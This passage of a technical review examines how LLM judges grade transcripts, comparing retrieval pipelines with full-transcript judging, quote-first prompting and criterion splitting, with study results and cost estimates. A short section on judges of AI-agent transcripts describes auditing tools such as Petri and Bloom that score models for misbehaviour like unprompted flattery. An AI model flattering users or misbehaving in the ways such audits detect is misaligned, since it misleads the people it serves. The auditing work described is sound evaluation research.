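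If these estimates are right, the pipeline left the balanced accuracy of these two models unchanged, even though it lowered their accuracy on the ordinary transcripts by 13 and 17 points. Most of that loss would then be due to the large share of met criteria in the set, and accuracy would barely fall for a class that failed half the criteria. The accuracy figures alone therefore can't show that these models became worse at telling good performances from bad ones. The pipeline could still do harm, since an examiner may care more about one kind of error than the other.

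The estimate of b is much less certain than the estimate of a. Rerunning the same prompt could easily change the number of correct verdicts by three. If the pipeline had judged three fewer flawed transcripts correctly, b for deepseek-r1-32b would fall from 0.16 to 0.11, while a would barely change. For qwen3-32b and GPT-4o, changes of that size are larger than b, so these results don't establish whether b is positive or negative.

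The assumption of equal rates is also doubtful, especially for b. In the flawed dialogues, where the student makes mistakes by design, the transcript often contains a failed attempt at an unmet criterion, which the first step can find. In the ordinary dialogues, an unmet criterion may never have come up.

A shift toward "not met" could have causes besides missed passages. The models had instructions to evaluate strictly, and a strict judge might fail a student because the excerpt lacks context, even when the first step found the relevant turn.

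When the helper tool splits composite criteria, the pipeline has to find evidence for each part and has more chances to miss some. On the ordinary transcripts, using the tool with the pipeline lowered accuracy by 6.1 points for qwen3-32b and 7.8 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.6 and 2.2 in a single pass. These larger drops are consistent with more missed evidence, but deepseek-r1-32b lost only about one point in the pipeline with the tool, and gpt-oss-20b gained nearly four.

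### Replacing the search with oracle evidence

A more direct way to measure the effect of misses is to remove them. Annotators mark the passages needed for each verdict, and the judge receives this oracle evidence instead of the retrieved passages, with the same model and instructions. Any improvement is the accuracy that was lost to imperfect retrieval.

Adding the full transcript as a third condition would also measure context loss. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of criteria with retrieved passages, 88% with oracle evidence and 91% with the full transcript. Misses and irrelevant passages then account for eight points of lost accuracy, and the loss of the surrounding text accounts for three. The remaining nine points are errors the judge makes even with the full transcript. If the judge scored lower with the full transcript than with the oracle evidence, the extra text would be hurting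 accuracy more than helping it. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Geathers and colleagues reports such a test.

Testing a judge on oracle evidence, the passages annotators mark as relevant, is difficult with a checklist. When a student never asks a question, annotators have no passage to mark. If they mark passages only for met criteria, the presence of any evidence reveals the verdict, and a judge could score perfectly without reading it. A fair test would also have to include passages for unmet criteria, such as the point where the question would normally come up. For a pass on "gives no false reassurance", the oracle evidence would have to be the whole transcript.

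In *Are Large Language Models Good Fact Checkers*, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 on AVeriTeC, a collection of claims with evidence that people had gathered as questions and answers. Given this evidence and no worked examples, the model classified between 57% and 72% of the claims correctly, depending on the prompt. It did worse when it had to supply the evidence itself. This isn't a clean measure of retrieval, because the model drew the evidence from memory instead of searching for it, and had to produce the evidence, the verdict and an explanation in one response.

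*Cherry-pick Override* uses annotated evidence from the same collection and runs no search. Scoring a judge inside a pipeline is difficult because its verdict can be right for the passages it received but wrong for the claim. Using annotated evidence avoids this problem, but the resulting error rates may not apply to a system that has to find its own evidence.

Researchers can also check the retrieved passages directly. *EvalMem* (2026), a framework for diagnosing long-term memory systems, has an LLM label each retrieval as a hit or a miss and compares answers based on retrieved evidence with answers based on oracle evidence. A retrieval counts as a hit if it contains enough to support the core fact. A criterion that depends on several passages would need a stricter definition, because a search can find the core fact and still miss a passage that changes the verdict.

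### How much of the error comes from retrieval

Several studies from 2026 separate retrieval errors from other errors, but none concerns grading transcripts. Most are about question answering, and one is about predicting people's choices. Their results can suggest how large the effect of missed passages might be, but not how large it is for a checklist.

*MOSAIC* (Tsang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested question answering over long conversation histories that include images, video and audio. Gemini 3.5 answered 784 questions under a series of conditions that each removed some help, and another LLM scored the answers.

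| What the model received | Score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| The required facts, written out | 84.6 | 15.4 |
| The original messages and media that contain them | 78.3 | 6.2 |
| Everything the search retrieved | 70.8 | 7.6 |
| Only the retrieved items that fit within set limits | 67.0 | 3.8 |

Retrieval accounted for 7.6 of the 33 points lost. Another 3.8 points were lost because the system found relevant items but dropped them to stay within limits on what it could send to the model. A transcript pipeline could have the same problem if it retrieves ten passages and passes on only five. The two losses together make up about a third of the total. The largest loss, 15.4 points, remained when the model had every required fact in writing, although some of it may come from scoring mistakes. (All losses are calculated from unrounded scores.)

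Their figures also show that incomplete evidence often does no harm. The search missed at least one required fact for 32.5% of questions, yet the score fell by just 7.6 points, or roughly one lost answer for every four questions with incomplete evidence. For the rest, the model may have guessed correctly or found what it needed in other passages.

The ratio might be higher or lower for a checklist judge. If each criterion requires three passages and recall is 0.9, the evidence would be incomplete for 27% of met criteria. At a ratio of one false fail for every four of these, the judge would wrongly fail about seven of every 100 met criteria. A judge that requires every part of the evidence could wrongly fail close to 27.

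*HippoCamp* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that search was not the main obstacle when agents answered questions about a person's computer files. It used annotated steps to trace failures, and the main problems were interpreting images, recordings and other non-text files, and basing answers on specific evidence. A plain transcript has no non-text files to interpret, so retrieval could well account for a larger share of the errors there.

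Diehl and Lim (2026), in *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction*, built something closer to a text-only pipeline. Each question requires linking facts from different paragraphs. An agent sees the titles of ten or twenty paragraphs and chooses up to six to read. A separate call then answers the question using only the paragraphs the agent read.

Two models gave 6,000 answers in all, of which 2,758 failed to match the reference answer. In 1,510 of these cases, or 55%, the agent had read every required paragraph, though some of those answers were probably right but worded differently. In the other 1,248, it had missed at least one required paragraph, and in 1,047 of those it had missed exactly one.

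The researchers supplied the missing paragraphs and reran the final call. This corrected 335 of the 1,248 answers (27%), while a rerun without the extra paragraphs corrected only 17, so missing evidence caused some of the errors. A paragraph was missing in 45% of all errors, but supplying it fixed only 12% of all errors. Counting every wrong verdict with a missing paragraph would therefore overstate how many were caused by the missing text.

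Diehl and Lim also eliminated misses by giving the model every paragraph in one call. Across six comparisons, the single call was clearly better than the pipeline once (by 3.1 points) and clearly worse twice (by 5.6 and 6.2 points), with no clear difference in the other three. It cost less than a quarter as much as the pipeline. The inputs averaged only about 2,100 tokens, much less than an hour-long interview, so selecting paragraphs sometimes helped even when length was hardly a problem.

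Their design keeps the agent's misreadings from reaching the final call, which sees the paragraphs but not the agent's conclusions about them. In a harder test, where the agent had to search more than five million Wikipedia paragraphs, GPT-4.1 Mini's answers during the search scored 43.6 for overlap with the reference answer. A new call that used the same paragraphs scored 64.8. If the first step passed on a summary instead of the original text, any misreading in the summary would reach the judge too. The design also doesn't protect against errors caused by a paragraph the agent failed to find.

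The models also had trouble recognizing when a required paragraph was missing. When they were allowed to ask for more paragraphs, they did so for 2,915 of the 6,000 questions, but only 49% of those requests were for questions where the agent had missed a required paragraph.

A model may answer worse when its evidence arrives in pieces, even if none is missing. Handa and Azad compared answers in the 54,876 pairs where every supporting passage was retrieved for both versions of the question. The answers scored 73.7 when the question came all at once and 62.1 when it came over several turns, a gap of 11.6 points that missed passages can't explain. The gap ranged from 4 points for Gemma-4-31B to 19 for Qwen3-14B.

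This matters for the French results because Huang and colleagues linked their pipeline's misses to evidence spread over several turns. Some of the errors could have occurred because the judge failed to combine the evidence, even though retrieval had found all of it. The comparison is loose, though, because the model in Handa and Azad's conversations took part in them and its earlier guesses stayed in its input, while a judge receives all its excerpts at once and hasn't yet given an answer.

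*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) is the study with the most similar material. An LLM interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, who then answered 25 questions about moral and social dilemmas. GPT-5 read each full transcript and predicted that person's answers. It made 453 errors on the 17 multiple-choice questions, and another LLM sorted these errors by cause.

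| Cause | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The transcript had no evidence that favored the right option | 385 | 85.0% |
| The model did not cite the relevant evidence | 17 | 3.8% |
| The model failed to combine evidence from several turns | 20 | 4.4% |
| The model cited the right passage but drew the wrong conclusion | 31 | 6.8% |

The first row has no real equivalent on a checklist, because if a transcript has no evidence that the student asked a question, the verdict is "not met". Among the 68 errors where useful evidence existed, GPT-5 overlooked it in 25%, failed to combine it in 29% and reasoned wrongly from it in 46%. These shares come from few cases. The model also had the whole transcript in view, so a pipeline could miss more evidence.

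The audit also shows how hard it is to count misses afterwards. The auditing model had both the prediction and the person's real answer. It found evidence for the right option in 15% of the wrong predictions, but in 63% of a sample of 60 correct ones. Su and colleagues then repeated the search without giving the model either answer. It found relevant evidence in 52% of all cases, and GPT-5 was about as accurate in those cases (43%) as in the rest (41%). Access to the outcome had probably influenced what the auditing model counted as evidence. The manual review in the French study may have the same weakness, since a reviewer who knows that a verdict is wrong will more easily spot a passage that the first step should have selected.

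## Whether quoting evidence helps when the transcript stays in view

Unlike an ordinary single pass, a retrieve-then-judge pipeline selects evidence before the verdict and hides the rest of the transcript from the judging step. An evidence-first single pass makes only the first change, so it can help show which change does the harm. Research on this is thin, but most of it points to withholding the transcript as the cause. Quoting evidence with the transcript in view has made little difference to most models and has helped one a great deal.

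A language model writes one token at a time, and each token can depend on everything before it, so a score written after the quotes can depend on both the quotes and the whole transcript. In the earlier notation, the verdict is J(T, E, c) instead of J(E, c). The model produced E from T, so the quotes add no information about the correct verdict, but the judge loses none either because it still has T. Quoting can still make the relevant turns easier to use by repeating them just before the score.

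A model can also ignore text that is in view. In the version of the tobacco interview where the patient corrects "ten" cigarettes to "twenty" in turn 8, a judge that quotes only turns 4, 6 and 9 may multiply the numbers in those quotes and wrongly accept the student's total of fifteen pack-years. The judge could have found the correction by looking beyond its quotes, which the second step of a pipeline that received only those three turns could not do.

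### Separating extraction from withholding

A clean test would give the same judge the quoted spans alone, the transcript alone, and both. Suppose the judge were right on 78% of criteria with the spans, 85% with the transcript and 86% with both. Adding the spans to the transcript would then raise accuracy by one percentage point, and removing the transcript when the judge has both would lower it by eight. None of the studies discussed in this section reports this experiment.

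Geathers and colleagues came close to a direct test. They gave the same four models the full transcript, with and without a request to list key statements first, and also tested them on extracts alone. Listing statements did no better than zero-shot prompting, but only the extracts lowered accuracy for every model. If picking out evidence were the main problem, listing statements should have lowered accuracy by a similar amount. The comparison is loose, though, because the lists and extracts came from different prompts and may have contained different passages. The zero-shot prompt also asked for an evidence-based justification, which may have reduced the benefit of listing statements.

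In the French study by Huang and colleagues, the single-pass judge also quoted evidence before giving its verdict, so that step alone can't explain why the pipeline lost accuracy. But they didn't test a judge that decides without quoting, so the study can't show whether quoting helped the single pass. They also left the relevance of the quoted segments for future work.

### Thirty therapy sessions

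Pillai and colleagues directly compared deciding first with quoting first. Expert supervisors had rated 30 therapy sessions on 60 items each, for 1,800 ratings. The original scale has three codes for whether the therapist did something appropriately, appropriately left it out, or wrongly left it out. The researchers counted the first two as met. An item can therefore be met when there is nothing to quote, in which case the judge has to decide whether the therapist should have done it.

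They tested three open-weight models, which a clinic can download and run on its own machines, and five ways of dividing the scale's 60 items among calls. The first put all the items in one call. The second used two calls of 30 items, one for general skills and one for specific skills. The third also used two calls, one for 24 easily observed behaviors and one for 36 that need more inference. The fourth used three calls, on the relationship, the structure of the session and the delivery of the therapy. The fifth used ten calls of six items each.

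The table gives balanced accuracy for three prompts: deciding first, quoting first, and quoting first followed by a round of self-critique. The column headings show how many items went into each call.

| Model | Prompt | 6 | 18, 18 and 24 | 30 and 30 | 24 and 36 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Decide first | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Quote first | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
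| Qwen3.5-9B | Self-critique | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma4-E4B | Decide first | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Gemma4-E4B | Quote first | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Gemma4-E4B | Self-critique | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Gemma4-26B | Decide first | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Gemma4-26B | Quote first | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Gemma4-26B | Self-critique | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

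Pillai and colleagues conclude that evidence-first reasoning improves the ratings, but most of the improvement came from one model. Across the five groupings, quoting first added an average of 12 points for Gemma4-26B, about one point for Qwen3.5-9B and less than half a point for Gemma4-E4B. With quotes, all three models averaged between 0.65 and 0.67. Gemma4-26B gained so much because it was close to guessing when it decided first, averaging 0.55.

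Gemma4-26B's main fault was leniency. The researchers also ran the judges on 288 sessions that no expert had rated and used the 30 rated ones to estimate how far off each judge's average was. Gemma4-26B overstated the share of items met by 24 to 28 percentage points when it decided first, and by about 15 when it quoted first. A plausible reason is that a model inclined to say "met" is less likely to do so after finding nothing to quote. But Gemma4-E4B was also too lenient, and with six items per call its excess was 16 points when it decided first and 18 when it quoted first.

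With all 60 items in one call, Gemma4-26B's Youden's J rose from 0.10 when it decided first to 0.38 when it quoted evidence first. That gain would matter in practice. If one group of therapists met 20 percentage points more of the items than another, the judge's ratings would show an average gap of 2 points when deciding first and nearly 8 when quoting first.

For Qwen3.5-9B, the only clear gain came with six items per call, where balanced accuracy rose from 0.67 when deciding first to 0.72 when quoting first. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap (0.64 to 0.69 and 0.70 to 0.74), but they may be too narrow if they treat ratings from the same session as independent. Three runs of the quote-first version gave 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72. The 0.72 in the table matches the highest of these, and the researchers report no repeat runs for deciding first, so the true gain could easily be three or four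 points.

The prompts also differed in more than their order. The decide-first prompt calls for a one-sentence description and forbids verbatim quotes. The quote-first prompt calls for an assessment as well as quotes, and it includes a rule for when missing evidence should lead to a score of 0. That rule alone might have made Gemma4-26B stricter. Qwen3.5-9B can also reason before it writes its answer, and its settings were meant to encourage this. It may have looked for evidence before scoring under both prompts, which would leave less to gain from changing the output order.

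### Agreement with the supervisors

No version came close to the agreement between the two supervisors, whose kappa was 0.71. Qwen3.5-9B reached 0.46 when quoting first with six items per call. The highest kappa in the study was 0.50, from Gemma4-26B with self-critique and all 60 items in one call. (Balanced accuracy is the safer measure for comparing the other versions. The paper prints the same five kappas for Qwen3.5-9B with self-critique as for Gemma4-E4B deciding first, which is probably a copying error.)

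Some of the gap may come from the transcripts. One item asks whether the therapist's tone of voice was empathetic, which text can't show well. Qwen3.5-9B's best version had a balanced accuracy of 0.87 on social skills training, where the therapist leads a role play, but only 0.53 on collaboration and 0.54 on feedback. The collaboration items include the smooth flow of conversation, which is hard to judge from one or two quotes. The low feedback score is harder to explain, because those items include asking for reactions to the previous session, which should be easy to quote. The researchers don't give the same breakdown for deciding first, so we can't tell from these scores which items quoting helps.

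A judge with moderate agreement can still detect differences between groups. Pillai and colleagues applied the same version to 102 sessions from a separate trial, in which one therapist delivered either cognitive behavioral therapy or supportive contact. The cognitive behavioral sessions scored significantly higher on four of five specific skills. In the original study, the average score for social skills training rose from 1.3 out of 6 in the first six weeks to 3.2 in weeks seven and eight, when the manual schedules it. These checks support the judge as a whole, but they don't compare it with one that decides before quoting evidence.

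After scoring, another LLM call used the quotes, along with the scores and assessments, to write feedback on a therapist's three weakest areas. Three mental health experts rated 30 samples of this feedback, half of them written with extra passages from the therapy manual. Average ratings for actionability, clarity and usefulness were at least 4.2 out of 5, with or without the manual. The experts did not rate whether the feedback overlooked something in the session, which is the error to expect when the model is given only quotes from it.

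### A critic that sees only the quotes

In the self-critique version, the judge quotes and scores as before. A second call acts as a supervisor and writes two sentences on each rating, assessing whether it follows the rubric, misses evidence or is too confident. The judge then revises its quotes and scores.

Compared with quoting first alone, this lowered balanced accuracy in nine of the ten comparisons for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-E4B, by up to seven points, and never raised it. Gemma4-26B did as well or better in all five groupings, gaining up to five points.

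The critic's prompt, as printed in the paper, may explain some of the harm. The critic is told to check whether the judge missed evidence elsewhere in the transcript, but it sees only the quotes, assessments and scores. Much like the second step of a pipeline, it can't know what the judge missed, and a confident but unfounded complaint could persuade the judge to change a correct score. The critics for the two smaller models had further handicaps, since Qwen3.5-9B's ran without reasoning and Gemma4-E4B's was limited to 512 output tokens. Gemma4-26B may have benefited because it was still too lenient after quoting, and the critique reduced its excess of "met" ratings further, to between 8 and 12 points.

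### Splitting the answer or the reference

An evidence-first judge also needs to know what to look for. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested this on short written answers. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decided whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partially or not at all. A correct answer that left out part of the reference counted as partially supported.

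Zhang compared four designs, each using one call with both the candidate answer and the reference in view. The first splits the answer into separate claims and checks each against the reference. The second splits the reference into claims and checks whether the answer covers each one. The third does both, and the fourth grades the answer as a whole using a rubric.

One question is about when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started. The reference answer gives July 1923 and adds that work on the arch began in October 1928, while the candidate answer gives only the 1923 date. When Claude Opus 4.6 split the candidate answer into claims, it found only one, confirmed it, and rated the answer fully supported. It detected the missing arch date when it split the reference answer instead or graded the candidate answer as a whole.

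The same thing happened throughout ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions whose complete answers cover several interpretations. The table shows the percentage of 200 incomplete answers that each judge correctly labeled as partially supported.

| Judge | Splits the answer | Grades it whole | Splits the reference | Splits both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.5 | 70.0 | 95.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.0 | 46.5 | 87.0 | 61.0 |
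| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 12.5 | 45.5 | 74.5 | 52.0 |

Splitting the answer into claims was worse than not splitting anything, because the claims can all be true and a list of them doesn't show what the answer left out. Telling the judge to consider completeness didn't fix this. On a sample of 50 answers, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78% with or without that instruction when it split the answer, and at least 88% when it graded the answer whole. Splitting the reference used 28% to 29% more tokens than grading the whole. Splitting both texts used even more and caught fewer omissions than splitting the reference alone.

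Splitting the answer worked well when the faulty answers were false rather than incomplete. On a set of common misconceptions, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite rejected 93% of the false answers when they were split and 87% when it graded them whole.

These judges were told to give the verdict first and list the claims afterward, so in most cases the lists probably couldn't influence the verdict. (Nearly a third of the outputs from the reference-splitting design had extra text around the requested format, which might have included reasoning before the verdict.) The instruction to check each part of the reference seems to have helped even when the model wrote nothing down before its verdict. When a judge that quotes evidence before its verdict does well, it is therefore harder to credit the quotes themselves, because asking for quotes also tells the model what to look for.

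The advantage of splitting the reference depends on how complete an answer has to be. Zhang relabeled 60 of the answers by hand and accepted nine that were correct but incomplete. Splitting the reference was the most accurate design for all three judges under the original labels but the least accurate under the new ones, where it judged 50 to 52 of the 60 correctly, compared with 54 or 55 for splitting the answer. The differences are small and come from one person's labels, but a looser standard should produce them. A checklist judge that demands every part of a criterion would similarly do badly if the examiners give credit for meeting most of it.

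### Which text to start from

When a judge grades a transcript, the criterion serves as the reference because it specifies what the transcript should contain. Zhang's results suggest splitting the criterion into its required parts and searching the transcript for each one. A judge that instead lists whatever looks relevant in the transcript and then compares the list with the criterion is more likely to miss an omission.

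If a judge split the pack-year criterion this way and found only turns 4 and 9, the entry for years would be blank. A judge with the whole transcript could go back and look for the missing number, but the second step of a pipeline could not. A fixed limit on quotes can also exclude needed evidence. Pillai and colleagues ask for one or two quotes, which can't cover the three turns this criterion needs.

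The French study offers some direct support for splitting composite criteria. With the full transcript in view, the helper tool that splits them raised accuracy on the flawed interviews by 6.1 points for qwen3-32b and 2.8 for GPT-4o, though it lowered accuracy by 1.1 for gpt-oss-20b. Huang and colleagues attribute the gains partly to correcting models that had been reading "or" as "and". The tool did not help these models on the ordinary interviews, where the student usually did everything the criterion mentioned.

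For a criterion such as "gives no false reassurance", the judge has to check each of the student's statements for a violation, much as the answer-splitting judges checked for false claims. Splitting the criterion itself doesn't produce a list of things to find.

### Judges of AI-agent transcripts

Developers use similar judges to look for misbehavior in AI systems. In Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025, an auditor model invents a scenario and plays the user while a second model responds. A judge then scores the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

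Petri's judge scores up to 38 built-in dimensions, such as whether the model flattered the user unprompted. Each dimension gets a score from 1 to 10 and a written justification that cites specific messages, according to *Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs' documentation for the current version. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* explains that the auditor can rewind a conversation and try something else, and that the judge reads the abandoned branches as well as the final one. The judge therefore cites evidence with the full record in view, but neither page states whether it writes the evidence or the score first.

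Descriptions of the original version also leave it unclear whether the judge quotes before it scores. HackerNoon's *Accelerating the Frontier* describes a judge that first extracts quotations and then bases its analysis on them. The original documentation, from safety-research, lists the scores first and the quotations last, although that may only be the order in which it presents the results. HackerNoon also credits the quotations with reducing invented details but gives no measurements.

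*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a related tool that measures how often a model shows one chosen behavior. A judge scores each complete transcript, and a "meta-judge" then writes a report on the whole set from the scores and summaries. The meta-judge can lose context just as the second step of a pipeline can, but the individual scores don't depend on it. On 40 transcripts that people had also scored, Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's had 0.75. That test compared judge models, so it can't show whether quoting before scoring would improve their scoring.

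Whether a judge writes its evidence before or after its score may matter less if it reasons first. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored the behavior of Petri's auditor on each dimension and gave a short piece of evidence for each score. Both ran with high reasoning effort, which let them search the transcript and weigh what they found before writing the score or the evidence.

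## Ways to reduce the losses and what each costs

Most remedies for a pipeline's errors lengthen the judge's input, which reduces the savings. In the earlier example of 20 criteria, with one call for each and cached tokens at a tenth of the normal price, a single pass over a 12,000-token transcript costs 34,800 units, or 1,740 per criterion. A pipeline with a search index therefore stops being cheaper once the excerpts for each criterion exceed 1,740 tokens, or 14.5% of the transcript. This percentage is the same for transcripts of any length. Without caching, the pipeline stays cheaper until the excerpts for each criterion are as long as the transcript.

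### Restoring the context

The most complete remedy for context loss is to have the first step return turn numbers, such as 4, 6 and 9, and to give the judge those numbers with the full, numbered transcript. The judge can start from the suggested turns and still look elsewhere. If the patient changes "ten" to "twenty" in turn 8, which the first step missed, the judge can still see the correction.

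If one call picks the turns for all 20 criteria, pointers add one reading of the transcript to the cost of a single pass. The total rises from 240,000 units to 252,000 without caching, and from 34,800 to 36,000 with it. The calls can share a cache only if both steps use the same model and every prompt begins with the transcript.

Nobody seems to have compared pointers with a plain single pass on interviews. The nearest evidence comes from Kumar and colleagues, who numbered the sentences of a source and required the judge to cite one for each complaint. False complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. But that judge chose which sentences to cite. A judge given pointers might look only at the passages they indicate. It would then miss what a pipeline misses and still cost as much to run as a single pass.

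Adding the turns around each selected passage restores less context. If the search picks turns 3, 4 and 9 of the tobacco interview, one extra turn on each side brings in 2, 5, 8 and 10, which includes the correction in turn 8 but not the thirty years in turn 6. Two extra turns on each side bring in turn 6, along with the rest of this short interview. Neighboring turns also help with pronouns, since the question that explains "it" is usually in the turn before, but they don't include a correction that comes ten minutes later.

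Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko (2026), in *Where Did the Evidence Go?*, include neighboring turns up to two away when they search long conversations, but they don't measure the effect. Even one neighbor on each side can triple the excerpts from 600 tokens per criterion to 1,800, which is past the break-even point of 1,740. Adding neighbors is therefore economical only when caching is unavailable or the selected turns are close together.

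Speaker names and turn numbers add very few tokens and let the judge see who raised a subject and what came first. *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* (2024), a comparison by researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Michigan, passes excerpts to the model in order of similarity but puts a position number before each one.

For criteria about the whole conversation, it makes sense to skip the pipeline and use a single pass. In the autism study by Lin and colleagues, using the full transcript for the five whole-session items and extracted evidence for the other three would have given an average kappa of 0.32. That is only slightly better than the 0.30 from using the full transcript for all eight items, and it was calculated on the same 40 children whose data showed the pattern.

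A person can sort a checklist once, because the criteria are the same for every student. When the questions vary, a model can do the sorting. In *Route Before Retrieve*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) give a model the question and the document's type, length and opening lines, then ask it whether to search the document for excerpts or read all of it. They tested this on LaRA, a set of questions about long documents, with answers scored from 0 to 4. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, scored 3.46 when it always read the full document and 3.32 when it always used excerpts. When it chose between them, it scored 3.47 and read the full document for only 29% of the questions. Each choice cost about a tenth of a cent, compared with 2.8 cents for reading 100,000 tokens.

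### Finding more of the evidence

The simplest protection against a retrieval miss is to select more passages than seem necessary. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?*, a model given one 300-word excerpt scored 20, and its score rose as the researchers added excerpts. With more than 50, it did about as well as with the full text. But 50 excerpts come to 15,000 words, and seven of the nine datasets are from a benchmark whose texts average about 7,000 words, so for many questions the model must have received nearly the whole text.

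A better query may find evidence that a longer list of results would miss. In Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko's system, EviCover, an LLM first turns the question into one to four requirements that someone could observe in the conversation. A question about whether a person behaves irresponsibly might become one requirement about behavior that affects others and another about an unmet obligation. EviCover searches for each requirement separately, and the LLM can mark it as covered only by citing a turn that the search returned. If a requirement is still uncovered, the LLM writes a new query, for up to four rounds. EviCover then assembles ten turns that complement each other, instead of the ten that score highest individually.

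The requirements for the pack-year criterion would be the daily amount, the number of years and the student's total. A query about years is more likely to find turn 6 than a query about tobacco.

The researchers tested EviCover on 108 questions about real people's conversations, which took place over 21 days and averaged nearly 900 turns. Annotators had marked 327 supporting turns. Of those with text, 63% shared no content word with the question, which is also the problem with turn 6.

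| | Ordinary search | EviCover |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting turns among the 60 best candidates | 172 | 188 |
| Supporting turns in the final ten | 114 | 124 |
| Questions with every supporting turn in the final ten | 36 | 38 |
| Answers accepted by an LLM judge | 61.1% | 62.0% |
| Retrieval time per question | 18 seconds | 42 seconds |
| Extra LLM tokens per question | 0 | 24,590 |

EviCover found more of the supporting turns, and the gains are larger than chance would explain. The gain in accepted answers could be due to chance, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.8 to +7.4 points. One reason answers didn't clearly improve is that few questions ended up with complete evidence. For 45 of the 108, EviCover never found all the supporting turns. For three, it found them but ranked some too low, and for 22 it dropped some when it cut the list to ten.

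EviCover's extra tokens per question are twice the length of a 12,000-token interview, so reading the whole transcript would use fewer tokens. EviCover makes more sense for records many times longer. A checklist version could also use fewer tokens, because someone could write the requirements once for each criterion. Choosing the final ten turns used about four fifths of the extra tokens, and a pipeline could avoid most of that by sending the judge a longer list.

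Some passages can be found only after another passage has been found. *π-CoT* (Wan, Gong and colleagues, 2025) breaks a question into sub-queries and answers them in order, so that each search can use the earlier answers. The sub-queries recovered at least one annotated passage for 23% to 32% of the questions where a single search had returned none, depending on the dataset, but the method used five to six times as many tokens as ordinary retrieval. Recovering one passage is often not enough. On the hardest dataset, MuSiQue, the method found every annotated passage for only 66 of 500 questions. It outscored ordinary retrieval by 22.6 points on those 66 and by 1.5 points on questions where it found none.

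### Splitting composite criteria

In the French study's helper tool, GPT-4o first divides each composite criterion into its parts. The judge evaluates each part separately, and a program combines the answers using the original "and" or "or". In the pipeline, each part also gets its own retrieval step.

For qwen3-32b, splitting raised single-pass accuracy on the flawed transcripts from 84.36% to 90.50% (11 more correct verdicts out of 179) but lowered pipeline accuracy on the ordinary transcripts from 86.03% to 79.89% (11 fewer). The table gives the change in percentage points for the four larger models that Huang and colleagues tested in every condition.

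| Model | Single pass, ordinary | Single pass, flawed | Pipeline, ordinary | Pipeline, flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3-32b | −0.6 | +6.1 | −6.1 | +3.9 |
| deepseek-r1-32b | +0.6 | +1.7 | −1.1 | −5.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −2.9 | −1.1 | +3.8 | −4.5 |
| gpt-4o | −2.2 | +2.8 | −7.8 | +1.7 |
| Mean | −1.3 | +2.4 | −2.8 | −1.0 |

One possible reason for the pipeline's losses is that each part of a split criterion needs its own retrieval, which can miss. If a student did all three things in an "and" criterion and the pipeline gets each part right 95% of the time, it will pass the student only 0.95³ = 86% of the time. A judge given the whole criterion might still pass the student after seeing two of the three, but the program can't. This strictness causes more errors on ordinary transcripts because they have more met criteria.

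Retrieval can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o and gpt-oss-20b also lost accuracy on the ordinary transcripts in a single pass, which has no retrieval step. The pipeline results are inconsistent too, since gpt-oss-20b gained accuracy on the ordinary transcripts and lost it on the flawed ones. The smaller changes could be due to chance.

Splitting a criterion therefore looks worth trying when the judge sees the full transcript, especially if the model misreads "or" as "and". A pipeline could split only the search, as EviCover does, and give one judge all the passages with the original criterion. This would also need fewer calls than the French method, which requires three verdicts for a three-part criterion and, in a pipeline, three retrieval calls as well.

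### Checking every segment for an absence

A search can't prove that the student never gave false reassurance, but a series of small checks can cover the whole interview. The evaluator cuts the transcript into segments that overlap by a turn or two, asks about each one separately, and passes the student only if none contains false reassurance. This takes about as much reading as a single pass, plus the repeated instructions and overlaps.

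False alarms accumulate across segments. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of clean segments, it will flag 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18% of clean interviews with ten segments. A flag should therefore trigger another call that uses the full transcript to make the final decision. This roughly doubles the cost for those 18% of clean interviews and for the interviews with a real fault.

The evidence for working through segments is mixed. When Lin and colleagues scored synthetic autism sessions one episode at a time, they got better results than a single pass on sessions full of contradictory behavior, but worse results when the relevant behavior was sparse and surrounded by routine talk. A single careless reassurance in an hour of conversation is more like the second case. However, their method combined scores for behavior of varying strength, while a segment check only has to detect one remark.

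### Reading the whole transcript when the excerpts fall short

A pipeline can keep most of its savings if it reads the full transcript only when the excerpts are insufficient. *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* introduced a simple version called Self-Route. The model receives the excerpts and either answers or writes "unanswerable". If it writes "unanswerable", a second call gives it the full text.

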